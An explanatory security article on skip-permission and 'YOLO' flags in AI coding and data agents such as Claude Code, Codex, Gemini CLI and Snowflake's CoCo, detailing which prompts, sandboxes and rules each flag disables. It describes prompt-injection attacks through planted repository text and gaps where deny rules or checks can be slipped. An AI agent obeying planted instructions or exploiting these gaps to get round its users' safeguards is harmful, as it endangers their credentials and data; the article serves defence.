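# Skip-permission flags in AI coding and data tools: what they switch off, why they exist and how security teams can contain them

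## What do an AI coding tool's permission prompts and sandbox control?

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands to complete a task. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can both run on a developer's own laptop. Some data platforms have similar agents that work on databases. Because these programs act on real files and live systems, most of them show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve a risky step before the agent takes it. Many agents also run commands inside a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a process can use. A skip-permission flag is a command-line option or setting that lets actions run without the prompts, and some of these flags also remove the sandbox. How much protection the user loses depends on what the prompts and sandbox covered.

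### From request to result

When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the program combines that sentence with a list of available tools and some facts about the working folder, and sends the whole text to the model, which usually runs in the cloud. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that the model then either writes a final answer or requests a tool call, which is a single action such as a shell command, a file edit or a database query. The program carries out the call on the developer's laptop, adds the output to the earlier text, and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool call. One message from the user can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

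For the failing tests, Anthropic describes a typical run of six steps: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read those files, edit them, and run the tests again. In Claude Code's Manual mode, reading needs no approval, but edits and most commands bring up a prompt. This small job therefore produces about three prompts, one for each test run and at least one for the edit. In Anthropic's example, the prompt for a test run shows the command `npm test` and a short description of its purpose. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and not be asked again about commands of that form, or refuse.

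The model only writes text. The program on the laptop turns some of that text into actions, so a permission check can happen after the model requests an action and before the program carries it out.

### Whose access the agent uses

By default, the operating system treats a coding agent's actions as the developer's own. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex normally runs with a real user's permissions. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Code can do anything the developer can do from the command line. An agent has a separate account with fewer permissions only if somebody creates one, as OpenAI did for Codex's sandbox on Windows.

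This access goes well beyond the project's source code. When a developer logs in to a cloud provider from the terminal, the login is usually stored on the machine, and the provider's command-line tool will use it for any process that the developer's account starts, including one that the agent starts. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* mentions that attackers also search developers' machines for API tokens, often in a file inside the project, and for the keys that open connections to other computers. An agent asked to fix a test can therefore delete a production database if the developer's credentials allow it.

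An agent's reach is everything its process can read, change or contact, including through stored credentials. The user can't always undo what the agent does within that reach. Claude Code saves a copy of a file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic notes that these copies can't undo an action on a remote database or a deployment.

### Mistakes and planted instructions

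The model can cause harm by mistake, such as by picking the wrong folder or incorrectly predicting what a command will do. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a command that deletes everything under a folder whose name is stored in a variable. If the variable is empty, the command deletes from the root of the disk instead.

Prompt injection is a deliberate attack in which someone plants text in a file, web page or tool result that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. It is possible because the loop described above returns every tool result to the model in the same stream of text as the developer's request, and the model has to judge which parts are instructions. Codex labels its messages to show how much weight each deserves, but that judgment still depends on the model. An attacker doesn't need access to the laptop, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. NVIDIA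 calls this the primary threat to coding agents. The entry points it lists include malicious code repositories, proposed code changes, project histories and the instruction files that agents load at the start of a session.

A mistake damages whatever is in the way, whereas an injected instruction targets what the attacker wants, often a secret to send elsewhere. NVIDIA's guidance covers injected instructions and leaves users to guard against inaccurate output. That division makes sense for a team that studies attackers, but a security team has to plan for both. Either one leads to an ordinary-looking tool call that would run with the developer's rights.

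### Whether an action runs, and what it can touch

Permission prompts control whether an action runs, while a sandbox limits what the action can touch once it runs. Course slides from UT Austin frame the distinction as two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?", and OpenAI's *Sandbox* also describes them as different controls that work together.

Prompts and sandboxes also fail in different ways. A prompt depends on how informative its text is and how carefully the developer reads it. A developer learns little from `npm test`, because the command runs whatever the project's test script contains. NVIDIA points out that once the script starts, the coding agent can't monitor or control what it does. A sandbox still restricts the script, because the operating system starts the command with reduced permissions and every process the command starts inherits them, as Wiesen describes.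 But a sandbox doesn't check whether a permitted action is sensible, so the agent could still delete a week of work inside the project folder.

In May 2026, the default sandbox settings in Codex and Claude Code let commands read almost anywhere on the machine but write only to the project and a few temporary locations. Codex also blocked network access by default, and Claude Code's sandbox allowed connections only to approved addresses, so a command could read a secret key but would have trouble sending it out. For this reason, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Codex turned its sandbox on by default, while Claude Code's users had to turn theirs on. If Claude Code's sandbox could not start, the program showed a warning and ran the commands without it, unless it was configured to stop.

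Some tool calls run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but leaves the built-in file-editing tools to the permission system. Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers, add-on programs that connect an agent to outside services, have to supply their own safeguards. If a team connects its database through an MCP server, the permission prompt may be the only safeguard between the model and the data. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026 Codex always required approval for an MCP tool call if the tool labelled itself destructive. This helps only if tools are labelled accurately.

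An automatic reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks tool calls, can also answer permission prompts in place of the user. As of autumn 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code starts interactive sessions with such a reviewer switched on in version 2.1.283 and later.

### Rules, and runs with nobody watching

Most developers want prompts for some commands but not all, so the products let users write rules. An allow rule lets matching tool calls run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call. In OpenAI's settings for its own staff, for example, commands that only view proposed code changes or inspect running services need no approval, even outside the sandbox (OpenAI, 2026, *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*).

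When two rules match the same command, the result depends on which one the tool checks first. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A deny rule for all Amazon cloud commands therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that a narrower allow rule permits. Docker's *Permissions* describes an agent that checks allow rules before ask rules. A call that matches both an allow rule and an ask rule would prompt the user in Claude Code but run immediately in Docker's agent, so a team can't safely copy rules between the two without checking them.

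The coding tool enforces these rules, not the model. An instruction file can tell the model never to publish code, but the model may misread that instruction or lose track of it in a long session. A deny rule would still apply, but the tool compares it with the text of the command, so the same action written differently may not match. Anthropic says such a rule isn't a security boundary around a program, and recommends the sandbox where the limit has to hold.

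Rules matter most in an unattended run, such as an automated build, where nobody is present to answer prompts. Turning off prompts in such a run can either block or allow the calls that would have needed approval. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode refuses all of them, so little runs beyond read-only commands and what somebody has approved in advance. Bypass mode, which a skip-permission flag turns on, lets nearly all of them through. Codex's "never" approval policy stops the prompts and leaves the sandbox as the user set it. Combined with a read-only sandbox, it gives an agent that can only read files.

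### One deletion under four settings

Suppose a developer working in a project folder asks the agent to clear out old build files, and the model generates a command that would delete `~/photos`, an ordinary folder in the developer's home directory, outside the project. The model may have mistaken the folder for leftover output or followed an instruction planted in a project file, but the computer treats the command the same way in either case.

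| Prompts | Sandbox | What happens | Who or what could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Off | The program waits for approval, then deletes the folder | The person at the prompt |
| On | On | The deletion fails inside the sandbox; going further needs approval | The operating system, then the person |
| Off | On | The deletion fails and no question appears | The operating system |
| Off | Off | The folder disappears at once | A rule or built-in check that matches the command |

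With prompts on and no sandbox, only the developer can stop the deletion. A developer who reads the path in the prompt will refuse. But if the deletion is inside a cleanup script, the prompt may show only the script's name, and approving it lets everything in the script run.

With both controls on, the operating system blocks the deletion, because deleting counts as writing and the sandbox allows writing only in the project. But Codex can prompt the user for permission to go beyond the sandbox's limits, and Claude Code can prompt for permission to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. A developer who approves such a request in a hurry can still lose the photographs.

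Turning the prompts off while keeping the sandbox removes that opening in Codex. The command fails, the model receives the error, and the agent has to carry on without the deletion. The project itself remains exposed, apart from a few folders that Codex keeps read-only, including the one that holds the project's version history. In Claude Code, a retry outside the sandbox goes through the normal permission process, as Anthropic described it in May 2026. Bypass mode removes most of the prompts from that process, so the retry could go ahead without anyone seeing it. A team that relies on this combination should set `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false to block such retries.

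With both controls off, the command runs immediately with all of the developer's rights. In bypass mode, Claude Code still prompts before deleting the whole home directory, the project folder or the top levels of the disk, but not before deleting `~/photos`. According to Anthropic, a deny rule against deletion commands would still work if somebody had written it beforehand and the command matched its wording. Otherwise, the developer would need a backup to recover the files.

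## What does a skip-permission flag switch off, and what can still stop the agent?

The skip-permission flags in Claude Code and Codex switch off different things. In Claude Code, `--dangerously-skip-permissions` turns off most permission prompts but doesn't change the sandbox setting. In Codex, `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox` turns off both the prompts and the sandbox. Claude Code still applies a few checks when its flag is on. Anthropic changed several of these checks during 2026, so the flag's effect depends partly on the installed version.

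### Turning on bypass mode in Claude Code

Claude Code has six permission modes, and the `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag selects the one with the fewest checks. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, the flag is equivalent to `--permission-mode bypassPermissions`. Users can also make bypass mode the default in their own settings file. Command-line flags override the settings files, which override the built-in default.

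A developer can't switch into bypass mode during a session that started without it. Another flag, `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions`, makes the mode available without turning it on. The developer can then reach it by pressing Shift+Tab, which steps through the modes. Bypass mode comes just before auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer judges the tool calls, so a developer switching to auto mode this way passes through bypass mode first. The status bar shows which mode is active.

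On Linux and macOS, Claude Code won't start in bypass mode from the root account, which can change any file on the machine, or under `sudo`, which runs a command as root. It skips this check inside a sandbox it recognises.

The first time somebody starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, Claude Code shows a dialog in which they must accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. If they decline, the program closes, and if they accept, it records the answer in their user settings and doesn't show the dialog again. A developer could accept it in a throwaway test project and see no warning six months later in a folder that holds production credentials. Unattended runs show no dialog, although Claude Code won't start a background session in bypass mode until the user has accepted the dialog in an interactive one.

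### Which rules still apply

Deny rules block matching tool calls in every mode, including bypass mode. Ask rules still bring up a prompt. Allow rules have no effect, because bypass mode already lets those calls through.

Suppose a developer has written three rules: allow `npm test`, ask before `git push`, and deny `terraform destroy`, which tears down cloud infrastructure. In bypass mode, Claude Code runs the tests, prompts before the push, and blocks the teardown. It also runs any command the rules don't mention, such as one that installs a package or changes a production database, so the rules protect only against what somebody anticipated. In Manual mode, Claude Code would usually prompt before running a command the rules don't cover.

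A mod that the user has installed in Claude Code can approve some calls that a deny rule would otherwise block, according to Anthropic. Mods, introduced in October 2026, are plugins that can change the program's behaviour more deeply than earlier plugins could. A team that relies on deny rules therefore needs to know which mods its developers have installed.

Some tools need a person to respond in every permission mode. Anthropic's list from September 2026 includes the built-in tool for asking the user a question, MCP tools that their developers have marked as needing user interaction, and connectors to outside services that an organisation has set to ask for approval. In an unattended run with the flag, Claude Code denies calls to these tools because nobody can answer.

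Claude Code also limits messages between agents. If one of a user's sessions messages another that is in bypass mode, Claude Code by default holds the message until the user approves it. This makes it harder for an agent that has followed a planted instruction to pass that instruction to other agents. But if the sending session reports that it is also bypassing prompts, the message goes through without approval, so the safeguard does little for a developer who runs several agents in bypass mode at once.

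Claude Code checks deny and ask rules before it applies the permission mode. If an ask rule matches in a session that can't prompt, Claude Code refuses the call. If neither kind of rule matches, the outcome depends on the mode and on two built-in lists of sensitive locations. One list covers protected paths, such as the version history in `.git`, the agent's own configuration in `.claude` and the files that run when a developer opens a terminal. Outside bypass mode, an allow rule can't approve a write to these paths in advance, because Claude Code checks for protected paths before it checks allow rules. Bypass mode removes the protected-path check. The other list covers deletion, and most of its protection still applies when the flag is set.

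### Deleting critical folders

Anthropic calls the folders on this list critical paths. They include the root of the disk, the folders directly under it, the user's home directory, and the project folder with every folder above it. On Windows, they also include the root of each drive and the folders directly under that. If the agent issues a recognised command to delete one of these folders, Claude Code prompts the user even in bypass mode. Neither an allow rule nor a hook (a script that a user or organisation attaches to the agent's tool calls) can approve the deletion in advance.

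The check also examines nested commands and short scripts inside a command. If Claude Code can't rule out that a command contains a dangerous deletion, it treats the command as if it contained one.

Anthropic describes the check as a guard against model error. It can help when an empty variable turns a clean-up command into one that erases the disk. But it covers only a short list of locations, which doesn't include cloud storage buckets, and Anthropic says it doesn't replace a sandbox.

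The user may be away from the desk when a prompt appears, because the session otherwise runs without them. In a terminal, Claude Code waits two minutes for an answer. If none comes, it refuses the deletion and tells the model what to do instead, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

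Claude Code has separate rules for deletions through PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell. In every mode, it refuses outright to delete the home directory or system folders instead of asking for approval. It also refuses deletions whose path ends in a wildcard, a symbol that stands for every file in a folder. In bypass mode, however, the PowerShell check doesn't cover the project folder. A team with both Windows and Mac users therefore can't assume that the same flag leaves everyone with the same protection.

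### Why plan mode stops blocking edits

Developers use plan mode to get a proposal before any code changes. Claude Code normally instructs the model to research and propose without editing, and it blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In an interactive terminal session where bypass mode is available, Claude Code keeps the instruction but stops enforcing the block. Any edit or command the model attempts while planning then runs without a prompt, although ask rules and the critical-path check still apply.

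Launching Claude Code with `--allow-dangerously-skip-permissions` removes the prompt before edits in plan mode, even if the session isn't in bypass mode. For example, a developer might start with the flag, work in Manual mode for an hour, and then switch to plan mode because the next task is delicate. Manual mode would have shown a prompt before an edit, but plan mode shows none, so the switch reduces protection.

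Most models will probably follow the instruction most of the time, but a planted instruction in a project file could compete with it.

In September 2026, Anthropic described this behaviour for every session with bypass mode available. On 14 October, the company added a one-time notice that plan mode won't ask before most edits or commands in such a session, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). By late November, the behaviour was limited to interactive terminal sessions, and plan mode's blocks still applied in unattended runs and in the VS Code chat panel.

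If the developer started with bypass mode enabled, the first option for approving the finished plan also switches the session to bypass mode. The option's wording makes this clear, but a developer who only wants to approve the proposed edits may not expect to lose all later prompts. The next option approves the plan and keeps a prompt for each edit.

### Codex's two settings

Codex has separate settings for the sandbox and the prompts. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes three sandbox modes. In `read-only` mode, commands can read files but not change them. `workspace-write` also lets them write to the project and a few temporary locations. `danger-full-access` removes the limits on files and the network.

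The other setting, the approval policy, determines when Codex prompts for approval. Under `untrusted`, it prompts before running any command it doesn't recognise as safe and read-only. Under `on-request`, the agent works freely inside the sandbox, and Codex prompts when the agent needs to go beyond it. Under `never`, Codex doesn't prompt at all. OpenAI also offers Auto-review, which sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer.

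`--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, or `--yolo` for short, combines the `danger-full-access` sandbox mode with the `never` approval policy. OpenAI intends it for machines already isolated by something outside Codex.

An ordinary task shows how this flag differs from the `never` policy. Suppose a developer asks Codex to add a charting library to a web page, and the agent runs `npm install`. This downloads the library and may run its publisher's scripts.

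With `workspace-write` and `never`, the sandbox blocks network access by default, so the download fails without prompting the developer. The model receives the error and can either report that it needs the library or try to draw the chart with what the project already contains.

With `--yolo`, the download succeeds and the scripts run outside any sandbox with all of the developer's permissions, so if an attacker has tampered with the library, the scripts can read the cloud logins stored on the laptop and send them elsewhere.

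Both configurations let the agent run without prompting the developer, but only `--yolo` gives it access to the whole machine. A team that wants uninterrupted runs can often install the libraries beforehand and then use `never` inside the sandbox. This takes more preparation, and some tasks will still fail because they need a network address or folder that nobody anticipated, but a failed task usually does less harm than a stolen credential.

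Removing only the sandbox may also remove most approval prompts. Under `on-request`, most prompts are for requests to leave the sandbox. Once `danger-full-access` has removed the sandbox, the agent has little reason to make those requests, so the approval policy may not make up for the missing sandbox.

Claude Code's flag doesn't turn off a sandbox the user has enabled, but bypass mode approves retries outside that sandbox unless they are blocked. To get something close to Codex's `never` setting inside a sandbox, a Claude Code user has to enable the sandbox and block those retries.

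### The same action in each mode

The table below compares four actions, assuming that no allow, ask or deny rule matches them and that Claude Code's sandbox is off. The Claude Code rows describe terminal sessions and combine Anthropic's September tables with its November changes. The Codex rows show four common combinations as of May 2026. "Reviewer" means the automatic reviewer.

| Mode | Edit a project file | Run the project's tests | Write to a protected path such as `.git` | Delete the home directory |
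|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code:** Manual | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| `acceptEdits` | Runs | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt |
| `plan`, bypass unavailable | Blocked until the user approves the plan | Reviewer, or a prompt | Edits blocked; commands go to the reviewer or a prompt | Prompt or refusal |
| `plan`, bypass available | Runs | Runs | Runs | Prompt |
| `auto` | Runs | Reviewer | Reviewer | Prompt, refused after two minutes |
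| `dontAsk` | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| `bypassPermissions` | Runs | Runs | Runs | Prompt, refused after two minutes |
| **Codex:** `workspace-write` with `on-request` | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | Blocked, unless the user approves going further | Blocked outside the project, unless the user approves going further |
| `workspace-write` with `never` | Runs | Runs in the sandbox | Blocked | Blocked outside the project |
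| `read-only` with `never` | Blocked | Runs in the sandbox, but can't write files | Blocked | Blocked |
| `--yolo` | Runs | Runs | Runs | No sandbox and no prompt |

The rows for `dontAsk` and `bypassPermissions` show opposite results, but a comment such as "runs without prompts" in a build script could describe either mode. Reviewers should therefore check the script for the exact mode name.

A developer can also avoid many prompts without the flag by using `acceptEdits` mode. The agent can then edit files and run common file commands inside the project without asking, but Claude Code still prompts for other commands and for protected paths.

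### How Claude Code's flag changed in 2026

At the start of spring, the flag still left prompts in place for some sensitive files. In its digest for the last week of April, Anthropic announced that `--dangerously-skip-permissions` would now skip the prompts for writes to `.claude/` and other protected paths. This meant that the effects of a mistake could outlast the session. For example, a changed start-up file runs the next time the developer opens a terminal, even if they have gone back to Manual mode.

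In early June, Anthropic (2026) tightened permissions for users outside bypass mode. From version 2.1.160, Claude Code prompts before it writes to files that can run code, even in `acceptEdits` mode. By November the protected list named more than 30 files, along with folders such as `.git` and `.vscode`. Users in bypass mode get none of these prompts, so each addition to the list widened the gap between that mode and the others.

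Anthropic has been stricter about what can turn on bypass mode. As of September 2026, a project's own settings files couldn't do so. If they included that setting, the session started in Manual mode, according to Anthropic. These files come with the code, so without the restriction, opening a downloaded malicious project could have switched off a developer's permission prompts. From 5 October, project files could also no longer turn on Claude Code's control of the Chrome browser, and from 6 November they could no longer reactivate an online check that the user had switched off, Anthropic says.

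The deletion check changed several times. On 23 September, Anthropic introduced the two-minute limit so that unattended sessions wouldn't stop at the prompt. On 22 October, it made the desktop app and VS Code refuse such deletions immediately in bypass mode. Both changes let the agent keep working without allowing the deletion when nobody answers. Version 2.1.283 extended the checks to deletions that PowerShell passes to Windows' older command program. By late November, the documentation also listed a prompt for deleting folders on external and other mounted drives.

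On 29 September, Anthropic also changed the default starting mode to auto for unattended runs that went through certain cloud providers or had usage reporting turned off. On 16 October it changed the default back to Manual, in which Claude Code denies any call that needs approval and doesn't have it. A script that relied on the default could have behaved differently after each change, so it is safer to set the mode explicitly in scripts.

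On 30 October, Anthropic added a setting called `blockWritesOutsideWorkingDirectories`, which stops the built-in file-editing tools from writing outside the working folders in every mode, including bypass mode. It doesn't cover shell commands, which still need a sandbox. An earlier setting stops the file tools from reading outside those folders and brings back a prompt for shell commands that Claude Code recognises as reading there.

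From 6 November, an ask rule that covers every shell command also applies to a tool that watches a live network connection, and bypass mode no longer skips that prompt. On the same day, Anthropic added a setting that refuses any call that would otherwise wait for a prompt. Three days later, it let mods that the model writes for itself turn on without asking in auto and bypass modes. A mod's own tool calls also no longer raise a prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule for them, although deny rules and organisation policy still apply. This makes an ask rule a weaker safeguard for security teams than it was in October.

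Users can now also turn off the last protection against deleting a critical path. Anthropic's November documentation describes an environment variable (a named value that a program reads when it starts) called `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS`. In version 2.1.311 and later, setting it to 1 lets shell commands delete critical paths in bypass mode without a prompt. Anthropic says users should set it only in an isolated environment whose contents they can do without.

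The variable must be set before Claude Code starts, and the program ignores it in a settings file. It has no effect in plan mode, in the desktop app or in VS Code's chat panel. It also stops working if any deny or ask rule targets the tools for shell commands, reading files or editing files. A team with such a rule, even one about an unrelated command, keeps the usual deletion check on its developers' machines. When the variable is set, Claude Code normally prints a line at startup showing whether it has taken effect. A user who sees that line without having set the variable should look for it in their shell's start-up files and remove it.

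## Which other coding and data platforms offer such a switch?

Many other coding agents have a switch like those in Claude Code and Codex, and developers often call it "YOLO mode". In Codex, `--yolo` removes the sandbox, but according to Google's documentation, the same flag turns the sandbox on in Gemini CLI. Data platforms such as Snowflake also offer the switch, and their agents can change tables on the vendor's servers, where a sandbox on the user's laptop has no effect.

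### Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, prompts users for approval by default before writing a file or running a shell command. According to Google's *Gemini CLI configuration*, as of August 2026 users could turn the prompts off with `--yolo` or `--approval-mode=yolo`. Google's *Core concepts* describes YOLO mode as "High risk, high speed." A milder mode, `auto_edit`, approves file edits automatically but still requires approval for shell commands.

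Users can make `auto_edit` the default in a settings file, but not YOLO mode, so a downloaded project can't turn on YOLO mode through its own settings. Google says users can enable it only from the command line, although Docker's *YOLO Mode* also lists a keyboard shortcut, Ctrl+Y, that toggles it during a session.

Gemini CLI's sandbox is off unless the user enables it or starts YOLO mode. It normally uses a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own files. On a Mac, Gemini CLI can use the operating system's sandbox instead. The default profile there limits writes to the project and a few other folders but allows network access and broad file reads, so a command could read a private key and send it elsewhere. Gemini CLI tries to remove secrets from environment variables before it runs a command, but this doesn't protect keys stored in ordinary files.

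Lyalin and Mullen (2026) announced in *An important update* that Gemini CLI would stop working from 18 June for free users and for subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans. Companies with enterprise licences and users with paid API keys could keep using it. Google's replacement is Antigravity CLI, which uses the same underlying agent as the Antigravity desktop app.

Antigravity CLI has a `--dangerously-skip-permissions` flag, the same name Anthropic uses. Nous Research, an AI company that documents the tool for users of its own agent, lists the flag, as does yolobox, an open-source program that runs coding agents in a container. Nous Research also reports that Antigravity CLI's terminal sandbox is off by default. A developer who moves from Gemini CLI and uses this flag as the nearest equivalent of `--yolo` could therefore have neither prompts nor a sandbox. Because this account comes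 from outside Google, a team should confirm it on its installed version.

The desktop app has several settings that control when it asks for approval. A reply in *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes two security modes, "Sandboxed" and "Full access". In Sandboxed mode, the app still asks for review when an action reaches outside the user's trusted folders. A separate setting lets terminal commands run automatically, and web access has its own list of permissions. Users can also choose different security settings for each project, so checking one project doesn't show how the others behave.

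For terminal commands, the permissive option is "Always Proceed". Agentpedia, a third-party guide, reports that this option still blocks commands on the user's deny list and that Google labels it "high autonomy, high risk". An intermediate option, "Proceed in Sandbox", runs commands inside the sandbox without prompts and asks for review before running commands outside it. This resembles Codex's combination of `workspace-write` and `on-request`.

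### GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Warp

GitHub Copilot can skip permission prompts in both its terminal program, Copilot CLI, and the VS Code editor, according to GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). GitHub calls this "yolo mode" or auto-approve, and in June it announced a way for enterprise administrators to disable it. In Copilot CLI, the flag is `--allow-all`, with `--yolo` as an alias, according to Docker.

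GitHub also lets administrators write deny rules. Its sample configuration includes one against a shell command that deletes a folder and its contents. Like Claude Code's rules, this rule matches a pattern in the command, so the same deletion written differently may get past it.

Cursor, a code editor built around an AI agent, offers auto-run as an option in its settings, according to Docker. A security team can't find that setting by searching scripts and command histories, as it could with a command-line flag.

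Warp, a terminal with a built-in agent, lets users set a permission for each type of action: always ask, always allow, or let the agent decide. According to Warp, its command-line agent decides by default when to ask about shell commands, file edits, file reads and MCP tool calls, and a separate auto-approve option grants it full autonomy. Under the default, the same model proposes a command and decides whether the user needs to approve it, so a planted instruction that misleads the model about the command could also mislead it about the need for approval.

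Some agents have no such flag. yolobox is designed to run every agent it includes without permission prompts, but its undated documentation lists no flag for opencode, an open-source coding agent.

### The switches compared

The table adds CoCo, Snowflake's agent, whose settings appear in Snowflake's *CoCo CLI reference* and *Permission modes*. A dash marks a detail that a team should check in the product itself. Teams should also check products outside the table, such as Windsurf, Amazon Q Developer, Kiro and Databricks, because they may also have a switch.

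| Product | Flag or setting | Effect | Default | Warning | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | `--yolo` or `--approval-mode=yolo` | Removes prompts and turns the sandbox on | Prompts on, sandbox off | "High risk, high speed" | Google, August 2026; warning undated |
| Antigravity CLI | `--dangerously-skip-permissions` | Removes prompts; effect on an enabled sandbox: — | Sandbox off | — | Nous Research, undated |
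| Antigravity desktop | "Always Proceed" | Removes prompts for terminal commands outside the deny list | — | "High autonomy, high risk" | Agentpedia, undated |
| Copilot CLI | `--allow-all` or `--yolo` | Removes prompts; effect on a sandbox: — | Prompts on | — | GitHub, June 2026; flag names from Docker, undated |
| Copilot in VS Code | Auto-approve | Removes prompts; effect on a sandbox: — | — | — | GitHub, June 2026 |
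| Cursor | Auto-run | Removes prompts; effect on a sandbox: — | — | — | Docker, undated |
| Warp's command-line agent | Auto-approve | Removes prompts; effect on a sandbox: — | The agent decides when to ask | — | Warp, undated |
| CoCo CLI | `--bypass` or `--dangerously-allow-all-tool-calls` | Removes prompts; the sandbox has a separate setting | Prompts on, sandbox off | Only for users who trust every action the agent might take | Snowflake, undated; sandbox default from June 2026 |
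| CoCo Desktop | "Bypass Approvals" | Removes most prompts; the sandbox has a separate setting | Prompts on | Comparable to running unverified scripts as root | Snowflake, June 2026 |

### How CoCo decides when to ask

Companies use Snowflake's cloud databases to store and analyse business data. Snowflake's agent, which it called Cortex Code in June 2026 and CoCo by September, writes and runs SQL, the language for querying and changing databases. CoCo also edits files and runs shell commands, so it can affect both the user's machine and any company data that user can change.

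Snowflake's *Security best practices for CoCo CLI* describes five risk levels for commands and file operations. CoCo runs SAFE commands, such as listing or displaying files, without asking, and it usually approves LOW-risk actions, such as creating a file. It prompts for MEDIUM actions, such as editing a file. In the default mode, it always prompts for HIGH actions, such as deleting a file or downloading with `curl`. It asks for extra confirmation for CRITICAL actions, such as deleting a whole folder. Snowflake calls this classification experimental.

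These levels do little to stop the agent from reading a secret. The SAFE command `cat` can display a file of stored credentials without approval, and the contents then go to the model. An approval prompt appears later if the agent tries to contact another address with `curl`, but bypass mode removes that prompt.

CoCo sorts SQL differently. It runs read-only statements (`SELECT`, `SHOW` and `DESCRIBE`) without asking. It prompts before writes, which Snowflake lists as `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` and `CREATE`. It also prompts before the agent switches to another role (a named set of database privileges) or another warehouse (Snowflake's term for the computing power that runs queries).

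The categories depend on the type of statement, not on how much data it affects. A `DELETE` that removes one test row and one that empties the customer table both count as writes, so the user has to read the statement to tell them apart. A query that retrieves every employee's salary counts as a read and needs no approval. Snowflake's list omits `DROP`, which removes a whole table, and `CALL`, which runs a program stored in the database, so a team that relies on the prompts should test both in CoCo CLI.

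Users can make CoCo remember an approval until they exit or indefinitely. CoCo saves lasting approvals in `permissions.json`. Snowflake's example allows two specific commands and every file write in one project. A few approvals as broad as the one for file writes can remove many of the prompts even with bypass mode off, so Snowflake recommends auditing the permissions periodically.

### Bypass mode in the terminal

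CoCo's `--bypass` and `--dangerously-allow-all-tool-calls` are the same option, so a search for "dangerously" would miss scripts that use the shorter name. Users can also type `/bypass` or press Shift+Tab to change modes during a session. Claude Code lets users switch to bypass mode mid-session only if they made it available at launch, but CoCo users can switch to it from an ordinary session unless their organisation has blocked it.

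Snowflake's *CoCo CLI Settings* also lists a saved setting, `dangerouslyAllowAll`, that allows all tools without prompts, and labels it "unsafe". According to Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)*, users on machines with a managed settings file can't use the bypass flag unless an administrator permits it.

Snowflake advises users to turn on bypass mode only if they trust every action the agent might take. This condition is hard to meet because the model chooses its actions as it works.

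In bypass mode, CoCo CLI still prompts the user for every SQL write if the environment variable `COCO_DANGEROUS_MODE_REQUIRE_SQL_WRITE_PERMISSION` is set. An engineer could then let the agent edit code and run tests freely but review each change to the database. For work that involves production data, this is a better starting point than bypass mode alone.

Unattended runs don't need bypass mode if their tasks are predictable. When nobody can answer a prompt, CoCo denies the call unless somebody has approved that tool in advance with `--allowed-tools`. A nightly job that only works with version history can have permission for `git` commands only. Permission for all of `git` is still broad, since some `git` commands publish code.

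Hooks can also approve calls. Snowflake gives the example of a script that approves shell commands before they run. A project can include its own hook configuration in `.cortex/settings.json`, so developers should read that file before they use CoCo in someone else's project. Otherwise, the project's hooks may approve calls that the developers expect to be asked about.

### Bypass Approvals in the desktop app

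CoCo's desktop app has two approval modes, Default Approvals and Bypass Approvals. As Snowflake described them in June 2026, switching to Bypass Approvals in one chat changes the mode for every chat in every project on that computer. A user who turns it on to rename a function across a test project could open a production project the next morning and get no approval prompts there.

Default Approvals has finer controls than the terminal program. Users can allow a tool once, for the current chat or permanently. For SQL, an approval covers only the exact statement, so changing a table or condition triggers a new prompt. The app may also prompt again for a `CALL` statement that the user has permanently allowed, because the agent can't always determine what the stored procedure will do.

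The app approves edits to most files automatically but asks about some that can affect how a project runs, including `package.json`, `.env` and anything in `.git`. Users can add their own patterns. If two patterns match the same file, the last one applies, so a broad approval at the end of CoCo's list can override a restriction above it. In Claude Code, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

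Bypass Approvals overrides all of these settings, but a few tools still prompt for approval. They include the tool that runs code in a live web page and the one that reads the clipboard, which may hold a password. SQL isn't on Snowflake's list of exceptions, so the agent doesn't have to ask before it deletes rows from a production table.

Snowflake considers the mode reasonable for repetitive, well-understood work in an isolated branch of a project, provided the user switches back afterwards. For an automation that runs overnight, it recommends Default Approvals, even though the job will stall if a prompt appears. Users can avoid most stalls by running the automation once while they are present and approving the tools it needs, because those approvals carry over to later runs.

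### CoCo's optional sandbox

CoCo CLI can run shell commands in a sandbox, but users have to turn the sandbox on. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the feature was still experimental in June 2026. It uses the operating system's controls on macOS, Linux and Windows, and Snowflake offers a version based on Docker containers. The desktop app has a separate sandbox setting for terminal commands.

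When the operating-system sandbox is on, commands can write to the project folder and a few of CoCo's own folders. They can't change shell start-up files or the settings that control remote logins, whatever the user has configured. They can read any file the user hasn't excluded.

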